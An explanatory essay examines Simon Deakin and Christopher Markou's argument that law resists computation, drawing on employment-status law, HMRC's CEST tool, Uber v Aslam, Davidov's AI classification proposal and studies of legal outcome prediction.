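# Simon Deakin on whether law is computable and the limits of legal AI

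## What Deakin means by asking whether law is computable

Simon Deakin is a professor of law at the University of Cambridge who specialises in labour law. The university also lists private law, company law, EU law, law and economics, and the empirical study of legal rules among his subjects. He took up a lectureship there in 1990 and became Director of its Centre for Business Research in 2013, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Director of the Centre for Business Research (CBR)*. Much of his work concerns legal evolution, the idea that legal concepts change by something like natural selection: disputes bring new facts before the courts, judges choose between competing readings of a rule, and precedent preserves the readings they choose. He and Frank Wilkinson applied this idea to employment in *The Law of the Labour Market* (2005). His work on artificial intelligence is more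 recent, and he has done nearly all of it with Christopher Markou, a legal scholar now at the University of Nottingham.

*Is Law Computable?* (2020), a collection of essays edited by Markou and Deakin, asks what computable law would do to the authority of the legal system, whether a "Rule of Technology" is displacing the rule of law, and whether anyone should build such systems at all. The book grew out of a one-day workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 December 2019. The college's announcement, *Lex Ex Machina* (2019), asked whether computation can capture legal categories that are social constructions, and what is lost if it cannot. The sponsors included LexisNexis and ThoughtRiver, which both sell software to lawyers.

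In the book, Mireille Hildebrandt writes about law in the form of computer code, Jennifer Cobbe about the interests that legal AI serves, and John Morison about surveillance and democracy. Roger Brownsword covers regulation by technical means, Sylvie Delacroix moral change, and Lyria Bennett Moses the uneven progress of legal AI. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch discuss whether the criminal law could punish an AI system, Dilan Thampapillai discusses copyright, and Markou and Lily Hands discuss the assessment of mental capacity. In *Review of Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou (eds), 'Is Law Computable'*, Keenan (2022) divides the chapters into those on the theoretical question of whether AI can simulate or replace legal reasoning and those on practical problems that data-driven technology already causes. Deakin and Markou's two chapters belong with the theoretical group, though one uses employment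 status as an example. The opening chapter, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020), describes the volume as a deliberate "push-back" against over-admiring accounts of AI in law, and no contributor takes the other side.

### Two ways to make a computer do law

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built legal expert systems, which are programs that apply rules people have written out by hand. They took a statute, asked lawyers to explain its terms, rewrote each provision as an if–then statement, and added software that chained the statements together. A user typed in the facts, and the program derived the legal result.

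Machine learning dispenses with the hand-written rules. Deakin and Markou take their definition from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who describes it as developing algorithms "through statistical analysis of large datasets of historical examples". A simple version shows the mechanism. Suppose a programmer has a thousand past negligence cases. For each one she records some features as numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and the outcome as 1 if the claimant won and 0 if the claimant lost. The program then calculates

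p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

for every case, where the w's are adjustable parameters and p is the estimated probability that the claimant wins. It starts with arbitrary parameters, compares each p with what the court really decided, shifts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats. Nobody gives it a rule of negligence. A large language model has billions of parameters and takes in text instead of coded features, but its training too consists of adjusting numbers to reduce an error.

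### Alarie's legal singularity

Deakin and Markou most want to resist the view of Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto and a legal-technology entrepreneur. In a 2016 article, "The Path of the Law", he predicted a "legal singularity", reasoning from two trends, the growth of data and the improvement of methods for drawing inferences from it. He says the singularity will arrive when these trends "make legal uncertainty obsolete" (quoted in Eliot 2020, *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*). He means an everyday kind of uncertainty. As he explains in the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, people who agree about what happened still go to court because they disagree about how the law applies to it.

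Once the singularity arrives, Alarie writes, law will be "functionally complete". Disputes over the legal significance of agreed facts will be rare, because the facts, once found, will map on to clear legal consequences. This is a narrower claim than the name suggests. People may go on disputing the facts, and disputes about law become rare without disappearing. (A 2023 book that he wrote with Abdi Aidid raises the stakes by promising a resolution that is instantaneous and just, as Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, reports.)

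Alarie's prediction also does not depend on superintelligence, though Deakin and Markou are inconsistent about this. Early in their chapter they say that Alarie does not treat human-level general AI as a necessary condition, but later they describe his singularity as an intelligence explosion in which machines design ever more powerful machines. The later description is of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity. Alarie calls his own idea "inspired by and different from" Kurzweil's, so doubts about runaway machine intelligence do not undermine it.

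Deakin and Markou mainly object that the legal singularity is implicitly a proposal to eliminate juridical reasoning, by which they mean interpreting rules, arguing from precedent and justifying decisions. Whether removing uncertainty would eliminate that reasoning depends on what one thinks the computer is doing.

### Four things that "computable" can mean

"Law is computable" could mean that a legal rule has ordered steps, that someone can score a law's content as a number, that a program can predict how a case will end, or that a program can take over the judgment. Deakin accepts the first two claims and, within limits, the claim about prediction, but he resists the idea that a program can replace legal judgment.

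In an interview with ACELG (2019), a research centre at the University of Amsterdam, Deakin said that an algorithm is an ordered process for converting inputs into outputs, and need not be mathematical. His example from the law of tort, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, is duty + breach + causation + damage = tort. The plus signs mean "and", since the claim fails if any element is missing. The formula gives the order of the questions, but a lawyer still has to answer them. Geoffrey Samuel, a comparative lawyer who reviewed the book, points to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the classic Scottish negligence case about a contaminated bottle of ginger beer. One can describe it as a case about ginger beer, about things people consume, about products, or about negligent acts in general. Each description would make the decision apply to a different range of cases, but Deakin's formula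 is the same under all of them.

Deakin has himself scored laws as numbers on a large scale. Between 2005 and 2016 his team built most of a dataset of labour laws covering more than 100 countries. The researchers tracked down the statutes and judgments, read them as trained labour lawyers, and settled on the meaning that other lawyers would accept as standard. They then applied a coding protocol, a set of written instructions for turning that meaning into a number, and compared one another's scores to catch mistakes. They and a group of econometricians could then run regressions on the scores to test, for instance, the claim that labour laws tend to cause unemployment. Deakin admits that some subjectivity was unavoidable, because there is no single correct way to design the protocol. He published it with a sourcebook of nearly 1,000 pages so that outsiders could check the scores. Because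 people interpreted the law before any of it was turned into numbers, the dataset shows that lawyers can summarise law in numbers but gives little evidence about whether a program could have done the interpreting.

Deakin and Markou concede that some systems have already beaten human experts at forecasting case outcomes, citing work on tax law and on the United States Supreme Court. They rightly warn that a program can do this from superficial clues such as the jurisdiction and the judge's political affiliation. A forecast based on the judge's party may be accurate but is useless as a reason for the decision, since no court could tell a litigant that she lost because of the judge's party.

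Eugene Volokh, an American law professor whom Deakin and Markou quote, argues for AI judges without relying on prediction. He would assess an AI judge by its written opinions, and if readers found those sound, he would not insist on any particular way of producing them. Deakin and Markou reply that a judgment is an exercise of power over people, legitimate only if the process behind it meets the procedural expectations of the society it governs, and a well-written opinion does not show that it does. Their position on replacing judges is still milder than their tone. Introducing their second chapter, they write that the limits on computation might make some legal problems non-computable, "but not necessarily all". They therefore leave room for automating some legal decisions, and the dispute is over which ones.

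### From Leibniz to the expert system

Deakin and Markou present the legal singularity as the latest form of a seventeenth-century hope that reasoning could be reduced to calculation. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, wanted an alphabet of unambiguous symbols for all basic concepts, with mechanical rules for combining them. He assigned prime numbers to these concepts so that people could reason by arithmetic, and imagined that they would one day settle disputes by calculating who was right. In his *Doctrina Conditionum* (1669), he tried the axiomatic method on Roman law, hoping to make law more precise and, ideally, predictable.

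Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, brought a version of the idea to American legal education in *Cases on Contracts* (1871). He saw law as a science with a set of principles and the reported cases as its data. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a member of Langdell's own faculty, made the best-known attack on this view. He wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that the life of the law had been experience and not logic, and in "The Path of the Law" (1897) he called the axiomatic picture a fallacy. The legal realists, the American scholars who followed Holmes, held that written rules do not decide cases and that judicial opinions often rationalise decisions reached on other grounds. In 1924 the philosopher John Dewey argued, more moderately, that how much certainty the law can offer is a matter of fact. He thought it could offer a good deal where commerce follows established practices,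 and much less where new inventions change how people deal with one another.

Legal expert systems revived the axiomatic approach to law and mostly disappointed. Deakin and Markou blame technical limitations and a gross underestimate of how complex legal reasoning is. They also argue that part of a lawyer's skill is tacit, so the experts could not state it as rules for a programmer. They credit the systems with some "middling successes". Bennett Moses's chapter suggests these would be found where statutes contain a calculation or a fairly simple decision rule, since those are the easiest to code.

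The history is persuasive up to this point, but Deakin and Markou then say that present-day legal technology still rests on Leibniz's and Langdell's assumption that law has a purified essence that can be expressed in mathematics. This conflicts with their own explanation that machine learning does not try to turn expertise into axioms. (They also blur the difference between the two methods by listing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, among the successes of neural networks. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and scored positions with a formula that its engineers had largely designed by hand.) A program that learns from past cases to predict what courts will do is closer to the view of Holmes, who advised lawyers to look at law as a "bad man" would, as a prediction of what the courts will do to him. Alarie's 2016 article even uses Holmes's title. The realists' objections seriously weakened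 the case for expert systems, but a forecaster can agree with the realists that judges do not deduce their decisions from rules and still predict those decisions.

Samuel (2023), in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, extends this history into continental Europe, which Deakin and Markou cover mainly through Leibniz. He borrows from the philosopher of science Robert Blanché a scheme in which every science passes through descriptive, inductive, deductive and axiomatic stages. He argues that Roman law passed through all four. The early Twelve Tables were descriptive, the classical jurists reasoned inductively from cases, the Renaissance humanists arranged the material for deduction, and the jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries tried to reduce it to axioms, an approach known as the *mos mathematicus* (mathematical manner). Many twentieth-century lawyers then abandoned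 axioms for a functional approach that drew on the social sciences. Samuel thinks that anyone who now dreams of a legal system with an answer to every question is going back a stage, which he calls a regression of legal knowledge.

Samuel's examples are stronger than the scheme. In 1689 the French jurist Jean Domat rewrote the Roman texts, a disorderly mass of problems and opinions, as a system of principles, and Robert Pothier did something similar in the next century. Students found the new versions easier to read, but they learned Domat's and Pothier's law instead of the Romans'. Samuel expects that translating law into a form a computer can apply will also produce new law, even if nobody notices the change.

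The other example concerns functional completeness. A Roman statute, the *lex Aquilia*, made anyone who unlawfully killed another person's slave liable to the owner. In the example, one attacker mortally wounds a slave, then a second attacker strikes him and kills him at once. The jurist Ulpian held the first attacker liable only for wounding, because the second blow caused the death. Julian held both liable for killing, citing older authority and arguing that wrongs should not go unpunished. The two jurists were applying the same statute to the same facts. Functionally complete law would need one clear result here, but the facts do not supply it, so someone has to choose between Ulpian's treatment of causation and Julian's concern for policy. Once a court or legislature has chosen, a program can readily apply that choice.

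Samuel's charge of regression is weaker. He describes deduction from a set of rules as the method of the original machine-learning projects, but it was the method of expert systems. A program trained on thousands of decided cases resembles the jurists of his inductive stage more than it resembles Domat. His charge fits Alarie's goal better than it fits machine learning itself. He also criticises Deakin and Markou's collection for neglecting analogy and metaphor, which judges rely on heavily. He doubts that the contributors can hold back automation, and expects robots to do much of the work of lawyers and judges by the end of the century, in judgments that will probably read just like human ones.

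### Zero or one

Deakin and Markou's most technical argument in the opening chapter concerns binary logic. Its steps are these:

1. A digital computer represents everything in bits, and a bit is either 0 or 1.
2. A computer can therefore decide a legal problem only in binary logic.
3. Legal technology therefore assumes that every legal problem is decidable as right or wrong, 1 or 0, by a Turing machine (the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer).
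4. Real legal problems depend on concepts such as "reasonableness" and "good faith", whose meaning shifts with the concepts around them and with the facts of each dispute.
5. Legal technology therefore misdescribes law, and hardens its open concepts into fixed computational "truths".

Binary storage does not limit a computer to binary answers. One bit has two values, but n bits together have 2ⁿ. Deakin and Markou themselves quote Francis Bacon's remark of 1623 that two letters in five places yield 32 different signs. Seven places yield 128, enough for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. In the negligence program described earlier, the recorded outcomes are all 0 or 1 and the machine stores every number in bits, yet p can be 0.71. If a user counts every value above 0.5 as a win for the claimant, the yes-or-no answer comes from the user's threshold, not from the hardware. Other programs rank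 precedents by relevance, and a language model can write reasons for both sides. Deakin and Markou half acknowledge this when they write, earlier in the chapter, that AI judges would treat judgments as "deterministic or probabilistic outputs".

Deakin and Markou's use of computability theory adds to the difficulty. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program gives the correct answer to every instance of it in a finite time. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Deakin and Markou attribute to legal technology the belief that law is Turing complete and that legal problems are decidable, as if the two went together, but they are in tension. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop, so a Turing-complete system always gives rise to some undecidable questions. A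 firm that sells contract software needs neither belief, because its product only has to be right often enough to be worth the price. A firm can also sell a forecasting tool without accepting pancomputationalism, the doctrine that physical reality is itself a computation, though Deakin and Markou suggest that legal technology commits its makers to it.

Law is also partly binary. A civil court has to hold the defendant liable or not liable, and Deakin's formula for a tort uses binary logic, with four conditions that must all be true. Writing alone six years later, Markou follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the whole legal system operates through a single distinction between legal and illegal. Markou adds that this distinction is too abstract to decide any particular case, so doctrines, rules and standards of evidence have to specify how it applies, and lawyers continually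 revise them. If that is right, courts and computers share a binary form, and any deep difference between them must lie in how the rules behind the verdict change.

The claim about open concepts still stands because it does not depend on the premise about bits. Deakin and Markou note that start-ups are competing to have their own interpretations of contract terms accepted as definitive. If parties and courts begin to defer to such interpretations, a word like "reasonable", which judges have adjusted from one dispute to the next, could stop changing in meaning. Attaching a probability to the output would not prevent this, since a figure of 0.71 would still be based on how judges used the word in the past. The argument also partly applies to Alarie, who promises a clear legal result for agreed facts, with rare exceptions. That promise is hard to keep if the categories change while courts are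 applying them. Deakin and Markou's main evidence that they do change comes from employment status, the legal line between an employee and a person in business on their own account.

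## Why legal categories resist automation: the example of employment status

Markou and Deakin (2019), in *Ex Machina Lex*, their second chapter in the book, accept that many aspects of legal reasoning have algorithmic features and could suit automation. Their objection concerns the categories that lawyers reason with. As they summarise the argument, and as Markou restated it in 2026, it runs:

1. Law is a social system that produces its own elements, so only law decides what counts as law.
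2. Lawyers and judges make legal categories, such as "employee", in the course of applying them.
3. The "right answers" that programmers use to train a legal model are therefore earlier legal decisions, and nothing outside the law can confirm them.
4. Legal rules are incomplete at the point where they meet new social facts.
5. A functionally complete legal system is therefore a mirage, and the pursuit of one wastes resources.

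Premise 1 comes from Luhmann, who took the term autopoiesis ("self-making") from biology. A living cell produces the molecules it consists of. Luhmann argues that courts, legislatures and lawyers likewise produce new judgments, statutes and contracts by connecting them to existing ones. A ruling that a courier is an employee has legal force because it rests on a statute or precedent, which in turn rests on earlier law. Markou stresses that society still affects law. Outside events can change the law, but only after somebody has put them into legal form. If a courier's earnings collapse, nothing happens in law until she brings a claim, perhaps for the minimum wage.

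Premise 2 describes what Markou and Deakin call reflexivity. When a court classifies couriers as self-employed because they may send a substitute, it slightly narrows the meaning of "employee" and gives every courier firm a reason to add a substitution clause to its contracts. A botanist who classifies a tree as an oak, by contrast, changes neither the tree nor the idea of an oak.

Premise 3 identifies a real difference between law and fields such as medicine. Programmers who train a model to find tumours rely on doctors' labels, but a biopsy can show that a doctor was wrong. If a tribunal is wrong about who is an employee, only a higher court can show it, and that court's ruling is another legal decision. This difference matters a great deal when a government treats a forecast of court rulings as the correct answer. It matters less for forecasting itself, which needs only a record of past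 rulings.

The conclusion about a mirage needs more support. Alarie allows for rare disputes, so a few gaps in the rules would not refute him. To refute him, new facts would have to unsettle the rules often and seriously enough to keep disputes about the law common. Markou and Deakin illustrate their case with labour law, where this can be checked.

### Where the line between employee and contractor came from

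Upex explains in *Workers and the gig economy* that people who work for others in the UK are employees, workers or self-employed. Employees have full employment rights, including protection against unfair dismissal. "Workers", an intermediate group, have some of these rights, such as the minimum wage. Tax law has its own version of this classification, and much revenue depends on it.

No statute gives a usable definition of an employee. Deakin (2021), in *Decoding Employment Status*, shows that judges have filled the gap with indicators, such as who sets the hours and who buys the tools, which they group into four tests that arose at different times. The last column below gives the share of people who would have failed each test, among those who called themselves employees but whose legal position was unclear. The figures come from a survey that Deakin and two colleagues carried out for the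 British government in 1999.

| Test | Typical indicators | Origin | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Duty to obey orders, supervision | Nineteenth-century factory discipline | 10% |
| Integration | Grievance procedure, staff benefits | Large firms of the mid-twentieth century | 30% |
| Economic reality | Own equipment, investment in a business | Mid-twentieth century, with the welfare state | 10% |
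| Mutuality of obligation | Regular work, right to refuse it | Late 1970s, after unfair dismissal laws | 50% |

The mutuality test is whether the employer has to keep offering work and the worker has to keep accepting it. Deakin argues that courts turned to it partly in reaction to the new protection against unfair dismissal, which put pressure on them to separate standard jobs from casual ones. Many casual workers failed the test even though they had no business of their own. Parliament then extended the minimum wage and limits on working time to "workers" as well as employees. By the survey's estimate, the protective laws then covered about 92% of the labour force, compared with the 87% who described themselves as employees.

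So the choice of test decides who has rights and who pays which taxes. California's Supreme Court made that choice openly in 2018 when it adopted the "ABC" test. Courts there now presume that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. Deakin reads this as a reweighting of familiar indicators, with economic reality counting for more and the written contract for less. The new weighting makes employees of many people who work through apps. A driver's status could change from self-employed to employee even if she works exactly as before.

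The survey also bears on functional completeness. It classed 64% of respondents as clearly employees and 5% as clearly self-employed, so doubtful cases, at just over 30%, were far from rare. But that figure is an upper limit, because the survey classed anyone whose work had a casual, seasonal, agency or fixed-term element as "ambiguous", and a court would have found many of these cases easy.

### The tax authority's questionnaire

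In 2017 HMRC, the UK tax authority, launched an online tool called Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST). A user answers a series of questions, and HMRC promises to stand by the result if the answers are accurate. Deakin examined the 2020 version and could not establish whether CEST weighs the answers against one another or just adds them up. In response to a freedom of information request, HMRC said that staff had developed the rules in a workshop and had documented only the rules they agreed on. Because staff developed its rules, CEST is a descendant of the legal expert system, and its faults are weak evidence about machine learning.

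The questions in CEST, HMRC's online tool for checking employment status, are better evidence of hidden choices about how much weight to give each answer. One of them is whether the client has the right to reject a substitute. A "no" strongly suggests self-employment, because someone who can send anybody has not promised their own labour. Deakin points out that a "yes" suggests very little, since clients also hire independent specialists for their personal skill. ContractorCalculator, a website for contractors and so not a neutral judge, complained that CEST gave the question too much weight. It retested the tool on HMRC's own cases and concluded that nearly half the results were either wrong or right for the wrong reason.

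CEST did better in HMRC's own check against 24 decided tax cases, where its results differed from the tribunal's in only two. In both, CEST's answer was worse for the taxpayer. HMRC had not appealed either decision, but explained that it would expect to contest similar cases in future and that the results "reflect that position". On this point, users who took CEST for a summary of the law were getting HMRC's position in a dispute.

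Judges conceal such choices too, so the problem is not peculiar to automation. English judges have compared deciding status to painting a picture, and an American appeals court complained that the factors are far too easy to manipulate to reach a result chosen in advance. By contrast, anyone with access to a simple fitted model can read its weights, and Deakin suggests using statistics to find out which indicators actually drive the courts' decisions. If HMRC had published its reasoning and the cases behind it, CEST might have made the law of status more open than the judgments do. CEST's gaps are also visible, because it gives no answer in what the magazine Tax Adviser calls a "rump of difficult cases".

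### Technology and law change each other

Legal categories also influence the technology and business practices that courts later have to classify. In *The Law-Technology Cycle and the Future of Work*, Deakin and Markou (2018) describe law and technology as separate self-producing systems, each part of the environment in which the other evolves, usually with a delay. They reject the idea that technology advances by itself while the law trails behind, and they also doubt that regulators can redesign a technology at will.

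Their main example is apprenticeship. Under the Statute of Artificers, passed in the 1560s, nobody could carry on a trade without first serving a seven-year apprenticeship in it. In *Hobbs v Young* (1689), a merchant who had served no apprenticeship hired qualified clothmakers to produce goods for export. The majority held that the merchant had broken the law because he was carrying on the trade himself, since he supplied the materials, paid the wages and stood to gain or lose. A dissenting judge thought the statute should be repealed.

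Other rulings helped employers. Early on, the courts had decided that the statute did not cover industrial trades that began after Parliament passed it. This exempted cotton spinning and framework knitting, which were among the trades where factory employment later grew fastest. By 1811 a judge was refusing to convict an unqualified mill owner because a conviction would endanger the valuable mills of "the first families in this kingdom". Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules two years later. The exemption plausibly helped decide where factories grew, although a history like this cannot separate its effect from that of cheap cotton or better machines. The mills' influence on the law is easier to see, since the judge gave them as his reason.

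Deakin and Markou see Uber as a modern version of the merchant in *Hobbs v Young*. The company drew up a set of contracts under which it merely licensed an app, while each driver ran a transport business and contracted directly with the passenger. Other companies use similar contracts, and Deakin says the mutuality test led to an exponential increase in standard clauses designed to deny employee status.

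An invented example shows what such drafting does to a statistical model. Suppose programmers fit a model to 100 past cases about couriers and obtain

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−0.5 + 1.5h + 1.5a − 3s))

where p is the probability that a court will find the courier to be an employee. The value of h is 1 if the firm sets the hours, a is 1 if the courier has to accept the jobs offered, and s is 1 if the contract lets the courier send a substitute. Otherwise each is 0. A courier with fixed hours, compulsory jobs and no substitution clause scores 0.92. The firm's lawyers learn the weights and add a clause that no courier will ever use. The score drops to 0.38, and the courier's working day is exactly as it was.

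The model had found a real pattern, since most couriers with a substitution clause in the 100 cases ran their own businesses. But once firms know that the clause makes a courier look self-employed, they can put it in any contract, and it is no longer good evidence that the courier runs a business. The programmers can fix the model by having it consider whether couriers actually send substitutes, but they would then be deciding that practice counts for more than the written contract, which is a question of law.

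Law differs from credit scoring because a court that meets the new clause can change the test for who counts as an employee. Borrowers game credit scores too, but a lender can eventually see who repaid, and cannot alter that fact by redefining repayment.

### *Uber v Aslam*

Something close to this happened in *Uber v Aslam*. Deakin and Markou's 2018 paper analysed the employment tribunal's decision as an example of the law responding to a new business model, not as a test of machine learning. The tribunal called the idea of 30,000 small businesses linked by a platform "faintly ridiculous". It pointed out that Uber fixed the fares, rated the drivers and logged them off if they turned down trips. It concluded that the drivers were "workers" whenever they had the app on, were in their licensed area and were willing to take passengers.

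The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed in February 2021, holding that courts should not start from the written contract, because Parliament passed the legislation to protect people whose employers can dictate the contract. The Court told lower courts how much weight to give the written contract as an indicator, and a model fitted to older cases might well have given it more.

*Uber v Aslam* supports premise 2, that courts remake a category as they apply it, but leaves open whether a machine can predict the change. Nor does the case show that a program would have got the result wrong. Uber had already lost in the tribunal and in two appeals, and in *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011) the Supreme Court had allowed tribunals to look behind the wording of a contract, so a decent forecaster would have expected the drivers to win.

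The ruling also did not settle the status of people who work through apps. The labour lawyer Guy Davidov points out in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* (2024) that Deliveroo changed its riders' contracts while it was in litigation with their union. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the riders had no employment relationship for the purpose of trade union rights, mainly because they were genuinely free to send substitutes.

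### How well programs predict status

Alarie and his Toronto colleagues Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon think employment status suits machine learning unusually well. They call it a "fact-intensive question of law", and it has a yes-or-no answer. Deakin cites their 2017 paper on predicting tax-law outcomes but says only that the techniques were at an early stage.

Later studies report high accuracy. In a 2023 study that Davidov relies on, Maxime Cohen and colleagues had law students read Canadian judgments and score the strength of each factor, then fitted several kinds of model to the scores. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%, and reached 96% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) once the researchers removed cases with missing information. Accuracy was somewhat lower on Californian cases. Alarie and Kathrin Gardhouse have reported 97% on American federal tax cases, but they mention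 the figure only in passing, without details, and both have links to Blue J Legal, a company that develops such tools.

The Canadian figures have limits too. The students worked from judgments, in which a judge had already settled the disputed facts and written them up to support a conclusion. A worker who wants to know her employment status has no such document. An accuracy figure also means little unless we know how often a program would be right by always guessing the more common outcome. But Davidov makes the fair point that easy cases seldom reach judgment, so a system that dealt with every working arrangement should do better than one tested only on litigated disputes. Cohen's system failed on some gig workers in new kinds of arrangement, where, according to premise 4, the rules no longer determine the answer. For most other workers, the line between employment and self-employment seems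 stable enough to predict.

### Davidov's proposal

Davidov wants to use that predictability on behalf of workers. He cites a 2015 European survey, based on about 36,000 interviews, which suggested that 32% of self-employed people without staff were really employees and that the status of another 15% was doubtful. He argues that the tests are vague, and that workers often cannot afford to sue or fear that suing would harm their reputation. They also have little power to refuse the contract they are offered. The status the employer writes down therefore holds unless a court overrules it, which doesn't happen in most cases.

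Davidov proposes that employers should no longer control this default. Before engaging anyone as an independent contractor, a business would have to apply to a state-run system and answer questions, drafted by labour lawyers, about how the work is actually done. The system would compare the answers with past cases and grant permission if it estimated the chance of contractor status at 51% or more. It would give its reasons fact by fact and send a copy to the worker, who could confidentially ask for a reassessment based on her own account. Lying would carry a significant penalty. Either side could still go to court, where the judge would have to ignore the prediction. Davidov thinks the plan needs AI because human officials could not handle the number of applications.

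He takes Markou and Deakin's objection seriously, quoting their statement that status categories are "dynamic, not static" and their warning that machine learning would freeze the law. He agrees that courts must keep developing the law and says they would under his scheme, although he expects the number of status cases to fall sharply. He thinks the important ones should still reach court, because lawyers will know that the system is least reliable in close cases and on new forms of work.

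This answers most of the objection that Davidov's scheme might freeze the law. Courts would continue to shape the category, and the system would drop or discount old cases as they did. At present the employer picks the default, so it is not the result of careful legal reasoning. Anyone who rejects the scheme for this reason has to explain why the employer's choice is a better starting point.

The courts may not hear the right challenges to the system's decisions. If the system wrongly refuses permission to a large platform, the platform can afford to appeal. Davidov admits that if it wrongly grants permission, the worker is in the same position as today. Employers would therefore bring a larger share of the cases from which judges develop the law, and those judgments would become the system's next training data. Davidov also concedes that employers might use the system to learn exactly which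 changes would get them past 51%. He replies that if the changes are real, there is no misclassification, and if they are not, the worker can still sue. But he also thinks workers seldom bring such lawsuits. A public body or trade union with the power and money to challenge doubtful permissions would help with both problems.

Davidov also argues that if 80 out of 100 judges would call someone an employee, then that is the law, and a litigant who gets one of the other 20 has been unlucky. He is more cautious when the odds are close to even. But a minority view can also be the start of a change in the law. The dissenter in *Hobbs v Young* was outvoted in 1689, but by 1813 Parliament had done what he wanted.

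Deakin (2025), in *Judging in the Common Law Tradition*, argues that the courts' highly elaborate case law on employment status has fuelled litigation over matters that a more policy-aware approach could have settled more simply. He adds that there are historical precedents for taking status decisions away from the courts, and suggests that policy makers consider them. Taking these decisions away from judges is different from automating them, but his suggestion means that his case against automation cannot rest on the value of leaving employment status to the courts.

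## Whether machine learning can handle new cases

Maxime Cohen's models predicted employment status well for most workers but failed on some gig workers in new kinds of arrangement. Deakin and Markou (2022), in *Evolutionary Interpretation*, give a general reason to expect that pattern. They argue that machine learning resembles the slow process by which law adapts to society, and so may help scholars understand that process, but they doubt that it can capture the reasoning a judge needs when the facts are new. The article predates today's chatbots, since Cambridge's repository received the accepted version in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

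### Appeals as error correction

Deakin and Markou define evolution as "direct fitting", a blind and repetitive process in which a system and its environment shape each other and gradually come to fit. Natural selection is their main example. They see law as following a cycle that runs through Deakin's earlier work. Disputes supply variation, judges and appeal courts select which readings of the law survive, and precedent retains those readings in concepts loose enough for later judges to narrow or extend. Markou also counts legislation, lobbying and academic commentary among the pressures on the law.

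They regard backpropagation, the usual method of training a neural network, as a version of this process because it also improves a system by repeatedly correcting its errors. Markou sees appeals and repeated litigation over the same point as the legal equivalent.

The likeness is fairly loose. Natural selection works on blind variation, whereas backpropagation calculates which way to move each parameter. Backpropagation also needs a recorded right answer to measure error, but an appeal court can check a judgment only against more law, as Markou and Deakin themselves insist. The comparison works better over decades, when pressure from outside the courts can reveal that a rule no longer suits the society it governs. A historian could, for example, train models on successive decades of judgments to find when judges began to use the word "employee" differently.

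Deakin and Markou treat deciding the case at hand as a separate matter. It depends, they write, on "the generative power of natural language" to carry existing precedents over to new facts. Judges soon had to do this with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the ginger beer case. In 1935 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, had to decide whether the same duty protected a man who had caught dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. The judges saw no logical difference between a harmful thing people swallow and one they wear next to the skin, so they held the manufacturer liable. In applying *Donoghue*, they also made its rule wider than a case about a drink required. Markou calls this ability to extend precedents forward-propagation, and says it lets lawyers break from precedent "in the very act of applying it".

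### One training step and one leading judgment

In computing, forward propagation means something much humbler, which a model with a single weight is enough to show. Suppose 100 past cases concern couriers whose contracts let them send a substitute, and the courts found 80 of them self-employed. The model multiplies an input x, which is 1 if the contract has the clause, by a weight w, which training has set at 0.8. Now a court decides a new case in which the clause is present but the courier is an employee, so the target is 0. One training step on that case, with a learning rate of 0.1, goes as follows:

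1. Calculate the output: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
2. Calculate the error, as half the squared difference from the target: ½ × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.32.
3. Calculate how fast the error grows as the weight grows: (0.8 − 0) × 1 = 0.8.
4. Move the weight the other way, by the learning rate times that figure: 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In computing, forward propagation is only the first step, the calculation of an output from an input. Backpropagation supplies the figure used in the third step. With one weight, calculating that figure takes a line of arithmetic, but in a network with many layers the program has to work backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Every trained network propagates forward in the computing sense whenever it receives an input, including one about facts that no court has seen. Deakin and Markou use the term for an ability they believe such networks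 lack, so the shared name is not evidence for or against networks having that ability.

After the step, the model still predicts a 72% chance that the next courier with such a clause is self-employed. If the programmers retrain it on all 101 cases to minimise the total error, the weight settles at 80/101, or about 0.79, so the new judgment has very little effect.

Courts treat a leading judgment differently. If the new decision came from the UK Supreme Court and held that a clause nobody uses is irrelevant, every tribunal would have to follow it at once, and the 80 older decisions would lose their authority on that point. Markou takes this contrast with machine learning from Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, who wrote in 2020 that "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

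Binns is right about ordinary training, but programmers can work around the problem. They could delete the 80 old cases, or give the new one a thousand times the weight. To do so sensibly, somebody would first have to read the judgment and decide which earlier cases it displaces, so a lawyer would still be doing an important part of the legal work.

### What forecasters had achieved

Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974, and other researchers tried neural networks on construction litigation in the 1990s, according to COHUBICOL, a research project led by Mireille Hildebrandt. The field has grown quickly since about 2015.

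Its best-known result comes from Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman, who published a model of the US Supreme Court in 2017. They tested it on almost two centuries of decisions, using only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes. Its inputs included the lower court, the area of law and the justices' voting records, but no legal arguments. Over the last century of the data, it beat a simple guessing rule by a modest margin of nearly 5%. Abdi Aidid and Alarie report figures above 90% for the economic substance doctrine, an American rule that lets courts disregard a transaction with no real effect or purpose besides saving tax. Markou says they offer this as proof that the legal singularity is feasible.

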